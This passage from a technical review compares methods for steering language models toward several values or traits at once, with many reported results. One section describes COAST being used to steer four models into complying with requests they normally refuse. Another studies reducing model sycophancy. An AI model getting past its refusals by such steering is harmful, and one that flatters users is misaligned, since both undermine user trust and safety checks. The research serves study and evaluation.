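### Judges and human raters

All these effects depend on a language model's judgements. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 50 of the questions again. The two judges agreed on 59.2% of individual comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.393 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But their net effects for corrected contrast directions, averaged over questions, were almost the same, at 15.3% and 15.4%. With a Llama model as judge, the effect rose from 4.0% to 13.5% on the full 200 questions. The choice of judge therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although individual verdicts are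 unreliable.

Five people also judged 240 of the comparisons. The researchers excluded one, whose answers had almost no relation to anyone else's. The majority answers agreed with the DeepSeek judge's at a kappa of 0.51. The table shows how often people chose the steered answer, with ties counted as not choosing it.

| Value judged | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Target value | 14.9% | 32.7% |
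| Other values | 11.5% | 13.6% |

The human results look more like the opposite of the automated ones, although Pan and colleagues write that the pattern is the same. In the automated results, the target value changed little and the other values clearly fell, whereas people saw the target rise and no fall in the others. The table can't rule out a fall, because it omits how often people preferred the unsteered answer, which is where suppression would show. The human study supports the claim that the correction makes steering more specific, but not the explanation that it does so by reducing spillover.

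### Requests for several values

The evidence is weaker for preference profiles that contain more than one value, as they usually do. Pan and colleagues tested five mixtures of two or three values in equal parts on the 3B model, with 100 questions each. The average net effect was −2.6% with plain addition and 1.9% with the correction, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

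They therefore also measured how well the pattern of changes matched the request. This measure is 1 if emphasis rises on exactly the requested values and falls on the rest by the same amount, and negative if the pattern goes against the request. Its average over these mixtures and a sixth, which requested all four values equally, was −0.30 for plain addition and 0.28 with the correction. A method that left the unrequested values unchanged would score below 1, because the measure rewards suppressing them.

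The correction did worse than plain addition when the requested directions were similar. For social justice with future generations (cosine 0.87), plain addition had a net effect of 15.5%, compared with 3.5% for corrected steering. Plain addition also did better for technology with future generations (cosine 0.76), but by a smaller margin. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the large opposing strengths needed to separate two similar directions.

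For the second mixture, their published cosines suggest a different cause. The user requests a weight of 0.5 for each of the two values, and the corrected strengths are about 1.1 for technology and economics, 1.8 for future generations, −0.5 for accuracy and −2.1 for social justice. Both requested directions get positive strengths, but the largest strength in magnitude is the negative one on social justice, which overlaps with both and had a requested weight of zero.

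A zero in the profile therefore holds that value fixed rather than expressing no preference. Someone who cares about technology and future generations may not mind if social justice comes up too. Leaving the social justice direction out of the Gram matrix would express that indifference and make the push much shorter. Pan and colleagues suggest regularisation for such cases but have not tested whether it improves the text.

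### Asking the model in words

The simplest alternative is an instruction such as "Please emphasize social equity and fairness in your response." On the same 200 questions, this had a net effect of 16.9%, compared with 14.0% for corrected steering, but the difference was not statistically significant. Instructions matched the mixtures more closely, with an average pattern score of 0.58 compared with 0.28, and they don't require access to the model's activations.

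The effect of a prompt depends heavily on its wording. On 50 questions, three prompts had net effects of 12.6%, 21.5% and 29.2%, compared with 15.3% for corrected steering. The most effective prompt assigned a persona, such as an environmental justice advocate. The contrast directions also come from persona prompts, so turning a prompt into a vector seems to lose about half its effect here.

Adding steering to an instruction still improves the result. On the first 100 questions, the plain instruction alone reached 17.1% and corrected steering alone 12.9%. Together they reached 27.7% with the steering at half strength, and the text was about as fluent as with steering alone. At full strength the combination reached 37.3%, but the text was somewhat less predictable. Steering also takes exact weights such as 0.7 and 0.3, which these instructions don't contain, though Pan and colleagues don't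 claim that the text reflects the difference between 0.7 and 0.6.

### When orthogonalising overcorrects

Even perfect algebra can only separate the vectors that it receives. In the earlier toy model of mixed labels, extraction gives h + rs for helpfulness and s + rh for harmlessness, where h and s are the effects of the two traits themselves and r is the correlation between the labels. Removing from the second its component along the first gives

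(s + rh) − [2r/(1 + r²)](h + rs) = [(1 − r²)/(1 + r²)](s − rh)

The result points along s − rh. When r is positive, this direction lowers helpfulness, although the aim was to leave helpfulness alone. At r = 0.3, every unit of harmlessness costs 0.3 units of helpfulness. The inverse Gram matrix gives the same direction, since it makes the projection on the extracted helpfulness vector zero:

(s − rh) · (h + rs) = r − r = 0

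A check of the projections would find nothing wrong. The fall in helpfulness and the harmlessness inside the helpfulness vector cancel each other out.

Recovering s requires subtracting r times the helpfulness vector, which leaves (1 − r²)s. At r = 0.3, orthogonalising subtracts 0.55 times that vector instead of 0.3. The value of r comes from the labels and can't be determined from the Gram matrix, which contains only the cosine of 0.55. Uncorrelated labels and two traits that really do overlap could produce the same cosine. In that case the extracted vectors would already be clean, and orthogonalising either one would damage it. Löwdin's symmetric method recovers h and s exactly in the toy model, but only because the traits are orthogonal, equally long and mixed to the same degree.

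A similar overcorrection might explain why spillover fell below 50% in the climate experiment. Pan and colleagues find that the contrast directions share a large component, which they interpret as a general tendency to be opinionated. Suppose that each of four directions is the sum of this shared component o and a component of its own, e₁ to e₄, all orthogonal, and that the directions have cosines of 0.7. Up to its length, the corrected push for the first value is then

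e₁ + 0.125 o − 0.29(e₂ + e₃ + e₄)

The correction removes most of the shared component. To cancel the remainder in the projections, it also steers against each of the other three values, which would make them less prominent in the text. With a separate estimate of o, perhaps from prompts that ask for a strong opinion without naming a value, one could remove only the shared component.

Some shared components may also be necessary for steering to work. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found overlaps between personality directions such as agreeableness and openness. Making all the directions orthogonal reduced these overlaps but made steering substantially less effective. The paper suggests that some traits depend on shared meaning that the model needs in order to write coherently.

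### Weighting the dot product by the model's activations

Gram-Schmidt and the inverse Gram matrix both use the ordinary dot product, which weights every direction in activation space equally. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes an alternative, the "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal by assumption.

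Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, weight directions by how strongly the model's activations normally extend along them. Their method, COAST, steers towards one direction d at a time. It rescales the current activation h to length 1 and looks for a new activation x of the same length whose cosine with d has a chosen value. Among all the candidates, it picks the one with the lowest cost

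(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of uuᵀ over activations u from ordinary text. The cost is the average squared change in the dot product with those activations, so moving along a direction that the model uses heavily is expensive.

The effect is easy to calculate without the condition on length. Among vectors v with a projection of 1 on d, the one that minimises vᵀΣv is proportional to Σ⁻¹d. Let d = (0.6, 0.8), and let Σ be diagonal, with an average squared activation of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. For v = d, vᵀΣv is 9 × 0.36 + 0.64 = 3.88. The vector (0.10, 1.18) has the same projection on d but reduces this value to 1.47, because its component along the first axis is small.

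No such formula exists with the condition on length, so COAST works in steps. It first rotates h towards d until the cosine reaches the required value. It then repeatedly moves x a little in the direction that lowers the objective most while keeping both the length and the cosine fixed. If the objective weights every direction equally, the first rotation already gives the answer.

This makes plain rotation the right comparison for judging the weighting. Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to comply with requests they would normally refuse, and tested their general abilities on six benchmarks. Averaged over steering strengths, COAST's success rate differed from that of plain rotation by between −0.7 and +2.1 percentage points, and accuracy differed by less than 0.4 points. COAST's accuracy was up to 20 points higher than that of adding a vector at the same success rate, but plain rotation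 gets nearly all of that benefit.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that the cost predicts damage, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 between cost and accuracy on each benchmark. However, the comparison includes different steering strengths. Stronger steering raises the cost and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of how strongly the model is steered would also correlate with accuracy.

When a user combines preferences, the inverse Gram matrix holds the projections on a few named directions at exactly the values the user wants, but it doesn't account for the rest of the activation space. COAST protects the directions that ordinary text uses most, without anyone having to name them. But a preference can matter to a user and still be rare in ordinary text. Caution about drug doses, for example, might contribute little to Σ, so COAST would do little to protect it. Nguyen and colleagues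 allow different weights on different features, which could protect such a preference, but their experiments measured general abilities, not other preferences.

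## Setting levels, rotating and learning the combination

Plain addition and the inverse Gram matrix both shift every activation by the same vector. Other methods make the shift depend on the activation, by setting each trait to a chosen level, rotating the activation towards a target, or learning from data how far to move it.

### Finding a usable range and setting a level

Ogasawara and colleagues first look for the range of strengths in which a steering vector works. At each strength they measure a score f, the average gap between the logit of the answer that shows the trait and the logit of the answer that doesn't. They then choose an interval from A to B that contains zero and minimises

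½(|f_min − f(A)| + |f_max − f(B)|) + γ(1 − [f(B) − f(A)]/(B − A))

The first term favours an interval whose ends reach the lowest and highest scores, and the second favours a steep rise between them (γ is set to 0.1). For power seeking in Llama 2 7B Chat, the interval ran from about −0.6 to 0.5, and the score fell again above 0.5. The strengths are rescaled so that −1 and +1 mark the ends of the interval.

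Rescaling prevents much of the accuracy loss that steering causes. In a test that steered a Llama model for truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias at once, adding the directions lowered accuracy by 19.5, 42 and 11.5 points without rescaling, and by 9, 8 and 0.5 points with it.

The next step is to set each token's projection on the steering vector to a target value, instead of adding the same amount to every token. Suppose the projection averages 6 for examples with the trait and 2 for examples without it. Level +1 then means a projection of 6, and level −1 means a projection of 2. If a user requests +1, a token at 5 moves by 1 and a token at 1 moves by 5, so both reach 6. Adding a fixed 4 would have moved them to 9 and 5.

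### Coordinates for several traits

With overlapping vectors, setting the second trait partly undoes the setting of the first, so the result depends on the order. Ogasawara and colleagues avoid this by describing the activation in coordinates. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the unit steering vectors u₁ to u_k. For an activation x, the algorithm is:

1. Find an orthonormal basis Q for the space that the vectors span, and compute V = QᵀU.
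2. Split x into its part in that space, Qq with q = Qᵀx, and a remainder r = x − Qq.
3. Solve Vz = q. The coordinates z are the amounts of each steering vector that add up to Qq.
4. Rescale each coordinate so that its trait's negative examples average −1 and its positive examples +1. Set it to the requested level and undo the rescaling, which gives z′.
5. Return x′ = r + QVz′.

The paper describes this as making the trait directions orthogonal, but the activation still moves along the original vectors. Since QV = U,

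x′ − x = U(z′ − z)

so changing coordinate j by 1 adds exactly u_j. Take economics and fairness vectors a and b with a cosine of 0.7, and an activation 2a + b. Raising the economics coordinate from 2 to 3 gives 3a + b. The fairness coordinate is still 1, but the projection on the fairness vector has risen by 0.7, as it would with plain addition. The inverse Gram matrix does the reverse. It moves the activation along the dual vector of a, which keeps the projection on b fixed and lowers the fairness coordinate.

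If a user adds an amount to each coordinate, the method is plain addition. It differs from addition only when the user sets coordinates to levels, because each activation then moves by a different amount and the order no longer matters. Like the inverse Gram matrix, it can't clean a contaminated vector.

### Warmth without sycophancy

Ogasawara and colleagues tested the method by requesting more warmth and less sycophancy, a combination that a therapy chatbot might need. Each trait's score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model preferred the answer showing that trait.

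| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, added in coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, coordinates set to levels | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Setting levels gives 13 points more warmth than plain addition at the same sycophancy, but warmth still ends 18.5 points below where it started, even though the user asked for more. The drop is mostly spillover from reducing sycophancy, which alone lowers warmth by 35 points, while the warmth vector alone raises it by 4.5. Adding these two effects predicts a warmth score of 31.0, close to the 30.0 that plain addition gave.

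The row for addition in coordinates needs another explanation, because it should match plain addition when the steps are equal. The steps probably differed in size. Before the adjustment for usable range, moving from level −1 to +1 covers the distance between the average positive example and the average negative one, while changing an ordinary strength from −1 to +1 covers twice that distance.

Ogasawara and colleagues think that warmth and sycophancy remain linked because some training items meant to show only one trait show both. Hardly any of their examples have activations in the region for warm but not sycophantic answers. Their checks make the warmth data a less likely source of the link. They had language models write each answer at five levels of warmth while keeping the content fixed. GPT-6 Astra reviewed 503 cases where the correct answer contradicted the user and found no version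 that endorsed the user's belief. The sycophancy items may be the source, since flattery often sounds friendly. They also suggest that the model represents high sycophancy and low warmth similarly, but if so, reducing sycophancy should have increased warmth.

### Where the improvement comes from

Broader tests on Llama 2 suggest that setting levels matters more than the coordinates. Ogasawara and colleagues held one trait at −1 or +1 and measured how far a second trait's score could move. For ten combinations with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87, plain addition gave average ranges of 1.55 and 1.79, respectively. Setting the levels one after the other gave 3.22 and 3.04, and using coordinates gave 3.22 and 3.51.

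They also measured sensitivity, the standard deviation of one trait's score as the other trait's strength varies. It fell from 1.51 with plain addition to 0.83 with coordinates. With levels set one after the other, it was 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set last, an average of 0.67. Compared with setting levels in sequence, coordinates therefore share the disturbance equally between the traits but don't reduce it. Sensitivity also fell by more than half for wealth seeking and myopia, whose vectors were nearly orthogonal (cosine 0.03). This suggests that much of the reduction doesn't depend on overlap between the vectors, and smaller steps would explain it.

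The results on other measures are mixed. With the second trait at −1, coordinates gave a wider range than plain addition on Qwen3-8B (0.69 against 0.54), but at +1 they gave a narrower one (0.38 against 0.62). When GPT-5-mini scored free text from Llama 2, coordinates beat plain addition by 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 10. Setting levels one after the other had almost no effect in that test, which is hard to reconcile with its success on multiple-choice questions.

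### Rotating the activation

Adding vectors can also make an activation too long. ORBIT, the method that Ghasemi and colleagues propose, turns the activation instead, and acts in every layer of the model. It works as follows:

1. **Build a joint subspace.** Each attribute gets a plane, spanned by its average-difference vector and the main remaining axis of variation among the differences. Singular value decomposition combines the planes into one orthonormal basis E.
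2. **Gate each token.** For each attribute, compute the projection s_k of the activation on its unit vector b_k. The gate is g_k = max(0, −s_k), so it opens only if the token points away from the attribute.
3. **Choose a target.** Add the vectors b_k, weighted by their gates, and rescale the sum to length 1. The result is t.
4. **Rotate.** Replace the part of the activation inside the subspace, h_in = EEᵀh, with a vector of the same length that points along t. The rest of the activation stays the same.
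5. **Boost, if needed.** Add a further push for each attribute, multiplied by its gate and by one shared strength. This step can change the activation's length.

Because step 3 rescales the sum, the gates set the mixture but not how far the activation turns. Only the boost grows as the opposition gets stronger. With a single attribute, a token at −0.01 turns all the way towards the target, while a token at 0.01 doesn't turn at all.

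The gate can also remove an attribute that is already present. Suppose a token has a projection of 5 on one attribute and −0.1 on another orthogonal to it. Only the second gate opens, and a rotation in the joint subspace turns the whole vector towards the second attribute, so the projection on the first drops from 5 to 0. The paper's pseudocode does this, though according to its overview the subspace can shrink to a single attribute's plane, which would avoid the problem.

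### Results for one to three attributes

Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with plain addition and with K-Steering, which follows the gradient of a trained classifier. The table shows average scores out of 10 for the requested attributes across the three models they tested.

| Attributes requested | Unsteered | Plain addition | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 3.92 | 6.14 | 4.28 | 6.43 |
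| Two tones | 5.04 | 5.80 | 4.95 | 6.16 |
| Three tones | 5.20 | 5.62 | 5.03 | 5.68 |
| One personality trait | 1.37 | 2.59 | 1.72 | 3.46 |
| Two personality traits | 1.70 | 2.15 | 1.79 | 3.61 |
| Three personality traits | 1.86 | 2.13 | 1.86 | 3.59 |

ORBIT clearly did better than plain addition on personality traits, with about the same coherence (between 84 and 90 out of 100). With three tones, its advantage almost disappeared, and plain addition scored slightly higher on two of the three models. ORBIT's geometric gain was positive in every test, which the researchers take as confirmation that all the requested attributes improved. But on Llama-3.2-3B with three tones, the weakest tone fell by an average of 0.99 points, the same drop as with plain addition.

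Most of the improvement comes from the boost. For pairs of personality traits on Qwen-2.5-7B, the unsteered score was 2.13. Rotation alone raised it to 2.43, and adding the boost raised it to 3.51. Because the boost is an addition, the advantage over plain addition may come more from the gates and from acting in every layer than from rotation. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.12 but reduced coherence from 82 to 57.

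### Why the gate makes proportions hard to set

In ORBIT, the mixture depends on how strongly each token opposes each attribute. Ghasemi and colleagues chose this over fixed weights to help whichever attribute is furthest behind. The pseudocode still includes a weight for each attribute, but this weight enters both the gate and the target, so it is effectively squared.

Suppose a user wants two orthogonal attributes in the proportion 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. No fixed pair of weights gives that proportion for every token. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a token with projections of −1 and −4 has a target that contains the attributes in the proportion 0.49 × 1 to 0.09 × 4, or about 1.4 to 1. For a token with projections of −3 and −1, the proportion is about 16 to 1. A token with two positive projections stays the same whatever the weights.

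The sign of a weight is easier to use than its size. With weights of +1 for a casual tone and −1 for an expert one, ORBIT raised the casual score from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowered the expert score from 7.31 to 1.41, while coherence fell from 95 to 84. ORBIT is therefore better suited to requests for more or less of a trait than to a weight profile such as (0.7, 0.3).

### K-Steering

Instead of fixing the geometry in advance, one can train a small network to decide how to combine the attributes. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train one classifier with two hidden layers to recognise every attribute from the model's activations. To steer, they compute

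L = −(average score of the wanted attributes) + (average score of the unwanted ones)

and move the activation against the gradient, a′ = a − α∇L. If the classifier were linear, this gradient would be the same everywhere, and K-Steering would just add an average of fixed vectors. The hidden layers let the direction change with the activation.

The K-Steering paper measured success by how much steering raised the probability that a separate classifier, applied to the last layer, gave to the requested attributes. Over five combinations of model and dataset, K-Steering raised this probability by an average of 42 points for one attribute, 19 for two and 8 for three. Averaged steering vectors raised it by 18, 14 and 4. The paper reports that K-Steering did best in every setting, but its table shows averaged vectors ahead for two tones on Mistral-7B (12 points against 9).

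K-Steering works by raising a classifier's scores, so judging it with a classifier could favour it. For that reason, Oozeer and colleagues also had a language model judge the text. Its judgments matched the classifier's in 10 of 15 cases, and random guessing would do at least that well about 15% of the time. With three attributes, the language model scored the averaged vectors higher in three of five cases. K-Steering's advantage is therefore convincing for one attribute but doubtful for three.

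Its poor results in the ORBIT comparison are not conclusive either, because Ghasemi and colleagues trained a classifier with half as many hidden units as Oozeer and colleagues did, and for 5 passes through the data instead of 30.

### MAT-Steer

MAT-Steer, by Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, keeps one vector θ_t per attribute but learns a gate for each:

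a′ = a + Σ G_t(a) θ_t, where G_t(a) = σ(w_t · a + b_t)

In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should open at "harmed" and stay nearly closed at "the". Here w_t is a learned vector, not the user's profile. Training makes the distribution of steered undesirable activations resemble that of desirable ones, which requires no matched pairs. Further penalties keep the gates closed on desirable text and limit how many open on undesirable text. Another penalty, on the sum of the squared cosines between the vectors, pushes them towards orthogonality. After steering, the method restores the activation's original length.

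On Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a test of truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% on toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% on bias. The best competing scores were 58.6%, 55.9% and 58.1%, respectively.

Removing the orthogonality penalty reduced accuracy on truthfulness the least, by 2.3 points, compared with 4.6 for removing the penalty that protects desirable text and 3.9 for removing the limit on open gates. But the orthogonality penalty is meant to protect the other two attributes, and these figures don't measure its effect on them. In a separate test, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on toxic sentences and 0.08 on neutral ones, so it opens mainly on the text that needs changing.

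### MSRS

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, give each attribute a private subspace and add one shared by all attributes. Their method, MSRS, averages the activations for each attribute and applies singular value decomposition to these averages. The leading directions, up to 60% of the sum of the singular values, form the shared subspace. MSRS then takes each attribute in turn, removes the shared subspace and the earlier private ones from that attribute's activations, and builds its private subspace from the main directions that remain. Attributes that vary along more directions get larger subspaces.

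A network then learns a change within these subspaces, and a mask weights each dimension between 0 and 1 depending on the activation. Training encourages the mask to give higher weights to the shared subspace and the relevant private one.

The shared subspace may not represent shared preferences. MSRS computes it from average activations rather than from differences between desirable and undesirable text, so the subspace's leading direction could represent whatever all text has in common. The private subspaces also depend on the order in which the attributes are processed, as in Gram-Schmidt.

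On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, MSRS raised the main truthfulness score from 45.6 to 56.3 and accuracy on bias questions from 60.8% to 64.5%. An earlier method with separate subspaces of equal size reached 53.2 and 64.1%. The advantage of MSRS was larger in following instructions, with a win rate of 36% against 21%.

Jiang and colleagues also report that MSRS improved helpfulness, coherence and brevity together on HelpSteer prompts. Ghasemi and colleagues got a different result when they ran the released code for both learned methods on the same base model. Their test aimed to lower verbosity, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 4.

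| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-Steer | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT, without boost | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

Part of the difference may come from the training data. MSRS and MAT-Steer learned from the rated responses in HelpSteer, which an older model wrote, and imitating weaker answers could make a newer model worse. ORBIT's vectors came from prompts that asked the steered model itself to be helpful, coherent or concise.

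### Steering tokens

*Compositional steering tokens* steer a model through its prompt rather than by editing its activations. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trains a new input token for each behaviour by self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. It then freezes these tokens and trains an "and" token that combines two behaviours.

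The tokens worked better than written instructions and other steering methods, and combining them with instructions worked better still. The "and" token also joined behaviours that its training had not included, and for larger models, training on pairs was enough. Ghasemi and colleagues describe the method as needing training for each combination, which doesn't fit this result. However, a program can check the behaviours tested. Emphasis on fairness is much harder to check, and the method may not transfer to it.

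### What a new preference requires

| Method | Work for a new preference | What decides the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Extract a vector, find its usable range and recompute a small matrix | The requested levels |
| ORBIT | Extract a plane, then tune the boost for each new combination | How strongly each token opposes each attribute |
| K-Steering | Retrain the classifier with the new label | The classifier's gradient, with equal weight on all wanted attributes |
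| MAT-Steer | Retrain the vectors and gates together | The learned gates |
| MSRS | Recompute the subspaces and retrain the network and mask | The learned mask |
| Steering tokens | Train one token and reuse "and" | Which tokens are in the prompt |

Only the coordinate method lets the user directly set a number for each preference. The learned methods could multiply each gate or score by a number the user chooses, but their main experiments measure whether attributes improve together, not whether the text follows the requested proportions.

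### Extracting a direction for the combination itself

All these methods start from separate attributes. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead extract one direction for the combination itself, then check whether combining the separate directions would have produced it. They use eight personality functions from Carl Jung's theory, such as introverted thinking and extroverted intuition. The theory is controversial in psychology, and they use it only as a set of labels.

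A Llama model wrote self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters. Each model under test then played the characters and answered a questionnaire, which gave every character eight scores. For a single function, Zai and colleagues took the ten characters with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest, and subtracted their average activations. For a pair of functions, they ranked the characters by the sum of both scores and did the same. They then looked for the weights that best reproduce the joint direction from the single ones:

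u₁₂ ≈ c₁u₁ + c₂u₂

When u₁₂ has length 1, the squared length of the remainder is the share of the joint direction that the single directions don't explain. The table shows the explained share, averaged over twelve pairs. The comparison replaces each pair's joint direction with the joint direction for two other functions.

| Model | Average length of remainder | Share explained | Share explained for unrelated pairs |
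|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 87% | 38% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 93% | 82% |

The single directions therefore explain most of the joint one, although Zai and colleagues emphasise the "substantial residual components". On Gemma, even unrelated pairs explain 82% of the joint direction, so its directions have a lot in common whatever the function. On every model, the single directions explained least for introverted sensing with extroverted intuition, leaving 36% to 46% of the joint direction unexplained.

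Some of the remainder is probably noise, because each direction is estimated from only twenty characters. Extracting the same joint direction from two separate sets of characters would show how much two estimates differ by chance. Without that comparison, the remainder is weak evidence that a combination contains something its parts lack.

The study also leaves open whether a joint direction steers better than a sum. Zai and colleagues steered Llama with one joint direction, for introverted thinking and extroverted intuition, and both questionnaire scores changed, but they did not steer with the fitted sum for comparison. The steered model answered the questionnaire itself, so the scores don't establish that readers would notice a difference in its writing.

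Once every character has scores, this method can produce a direction for a mixed preference profile without new annotation. Researchers can rank the characters by, for example, 0.7 times one score plus 0.3 times another, and extract a direction for that mixture. But the ranking ignores the other six functions, so if characters who score high on the mixture also tend to score high on a third function, the joint direction will include that function too.

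## Steering towards the values of different groups

Unlike a single user, a group can't say which preferences to emphasise, so researchers estimate its preference profile from its members' survey answers or annotations. They need a list of values, a strength for each value and a rule for combining many people's answers into one number.

### From survey answers to a preference profile

The lists of values usually come from psychology. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Moral foundations theory lists care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Extracting a vector for each value turns such a list into a set of preference directions.

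Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other, so the theory implies entanglement. If the ten vectors lay on a circle in a plane, they would span only two dimensions. Their Gram matrix would have no inverse, and setting two of the values would usually determine the other eight. Vectors from a real model span more dimensions, but the theory gives no reason to expect them to be orthogonal.

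In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) build value profiles for 22 groups from OpinionQA, a dataset of American opinion surveys that records each respondent's demographics. They score every answer option from −10 (strongly opposes a value) to 10 (strongly supports it) and average the scores for each question, weighting each option by the share of the group that chose it. They then combine these averages across questions, giving more weight to answers whose meaning is close to the value.

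Averaging hides disagreement within a group. Suppose one answer scores 5 for security and the other −5. If 60% of a group choose the first and 40% the second, the group's strength is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. A group whose members all choose an answer that scores 1 also has a strength of 1, so the profile doesn't show whether a group is divided over security or mildly in favour of it.

Sorting people into types loses information about how similar their values are. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) uses ten questions from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, to place each respondent on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. It splits both axes at zero, which gives four types. Two people with almost identical answers can therefore be assigned different types, and someone with moderate scores can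 be assigned the same type as someone with extreme ones.

### Directions for values and directions for groups

A value direction represents a change in what a text emphasises, such as more weight on tradition, while a group direction represents whatever distinguishes two sets of texts associated with different people. For example, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) takes its race vectors from texts in African American Language and their equivalents in White Mainstream English, and its gender vectors from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes. These vectors suit the paper's aim of checking whether a model's decisions depend on race or gender, but a chatbot steered with them might pick up a dialect or a stereotype without representing anyone's opinions better.

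A value direction keeps what to emphasise separate from who wants it. Disagreement within a group is lost only if someone averages the members' answers into a single steering strength. A group direction builds that average into the vector, so steering with it moves every output towards the same typical member.

A model can match a group's average answers and still give less varied answers than the group does. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a model adapted to answer as members of different demographic groups. OpinionGPT came closer than the unsteered model to the real distribution of answers for every group, and persona prompts did so for every group except liberals. But the steered answers varied less than people's real answers, partly because the models sometimes gave the same answer every time. This happened more often with persona prompts.

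### VISPA: one value per draft

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, avoid interference between value vectors by never adding them. Their method keeps a pool of 31 values: Schwartz's ten, six cultural dimensions such as individualism, seven moral theories, four values related to AI safety, and four ideas that they consider underrepresented in Western research, such as karma and honour. For each question, the method works as follows:

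1. A language-inference model, which judges whether one text implies another, scores how relevant each value is to the question. The method keeps the top six.
2. A steered model writes a separate comment for each of the six values.
3. A main model uses the comments to write the final answer. It summarises all of them when the aim is to cover many views, but uses only the most fitting one when a user has requested a particular value.

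The vectors come from pairs of texts that describe the same scenario but take opposite stances on the value. Zheng and colleagues compare three ways of setting the direction and strength:

- **Projection:** the direction is the first principal component of the activation differences, and the strength is always 1.
- **Averaging:** the direction is the average difference, and the strength is 0.5 or a value from earlier work.
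- **Probe:** the direction comes from a classifier that detects the value, and the strength depends on the activation.

The probe version, which is the default, makes the smallest push that brings the classifier's confidence up to a threshold P₀. If the classifier computes σ(p · h + b), where p is its list of weights, the required strength is

α = [log(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − p · h − b] / ‖p‖

or zero if the confidence is already high enough. With P₀ = 0.9, the logarithm is about 2.2. If ‖p‖ = 2 and the current score p · h + b is −1, the push is 1.6, and if the score is 3, there is no push. This avoids steering harder than necessary, but the threshold belongs to the value rather than to the user, so a request for 0.7 of one value and 0.3 of another has no effect on the strengths.

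The main test measured how many of the values relevant to a health-related situation appeared in the answer. ModPlural combines comments from several fine-tuned models, and Ethos prompts a single model to play several roles.

| Main model | Unmodified | ModPlural | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 35.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% | 36.5% |
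| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9% | 24.5% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4% | 14.8% | 22.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3% | 25.1% | 42.7% | 37.9% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 34.9% |

VISPA covered the most values with five of the seven models, while role-playing prompts did better with both Qwen models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steering, because LLaMA3-8B writes VISPA's comments regardless of which main model writes the answer. Some of the large gain on LLaMA2-7B may come from using the newer model. With LLaMA3-8B as the main model, VISPA's advantage over Ethos is 5.3 points. A closer test would prompt LLaMA3-8B in words for the same six values instead of steering it.

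On general questions with LLaMA2-13B, VISPA and Ethos were about equal in coverage (30.3% against 30.0%) and in following a requested value (37.3% against 37.7%). VISPA was clearly better at matching the distribution of people's answers, with a distance of 0.25 against 0.38, where lower is better. Two volunteers compared answers to 100 health scenarios and preferred VISPA's in 55% of cases and Ethos's in 15%. The rest were ties.

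Choosing relevant values raised coverage only slightly. Averaged over six main models, coverage was 34.7% with six random values, 36.3% with Schwartz's ten and 36.7% with the six selected ones. Selection helped more in matching answer distributions, where the average distances were 0.27, 0.25 and 0.23 respectively.

A value can also be relevant to a situation without anyone holding it. "Harmfulness" ranked first for 35% of the situations in the coverage test, probably because so many of them involve possible harm. The training pairs contrast text that expresses a value with text that opposes it, so steering towards harmfulness could produce a comment in favour of harm rather than a warning against it.

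### VALUEFLOW: requests at different intensities

Kim and colleagues use the same scale, from −10 to 10, to describe group profiles and to measure how well a model follows those profiles. They had models compare pairs of texts on how strongly each supported a value, with about 10,000 texts for each of 32 values. A Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into scores. To score a new answer, a judge model ranks it among five texts with known scores, and repeats this three times with different texts.

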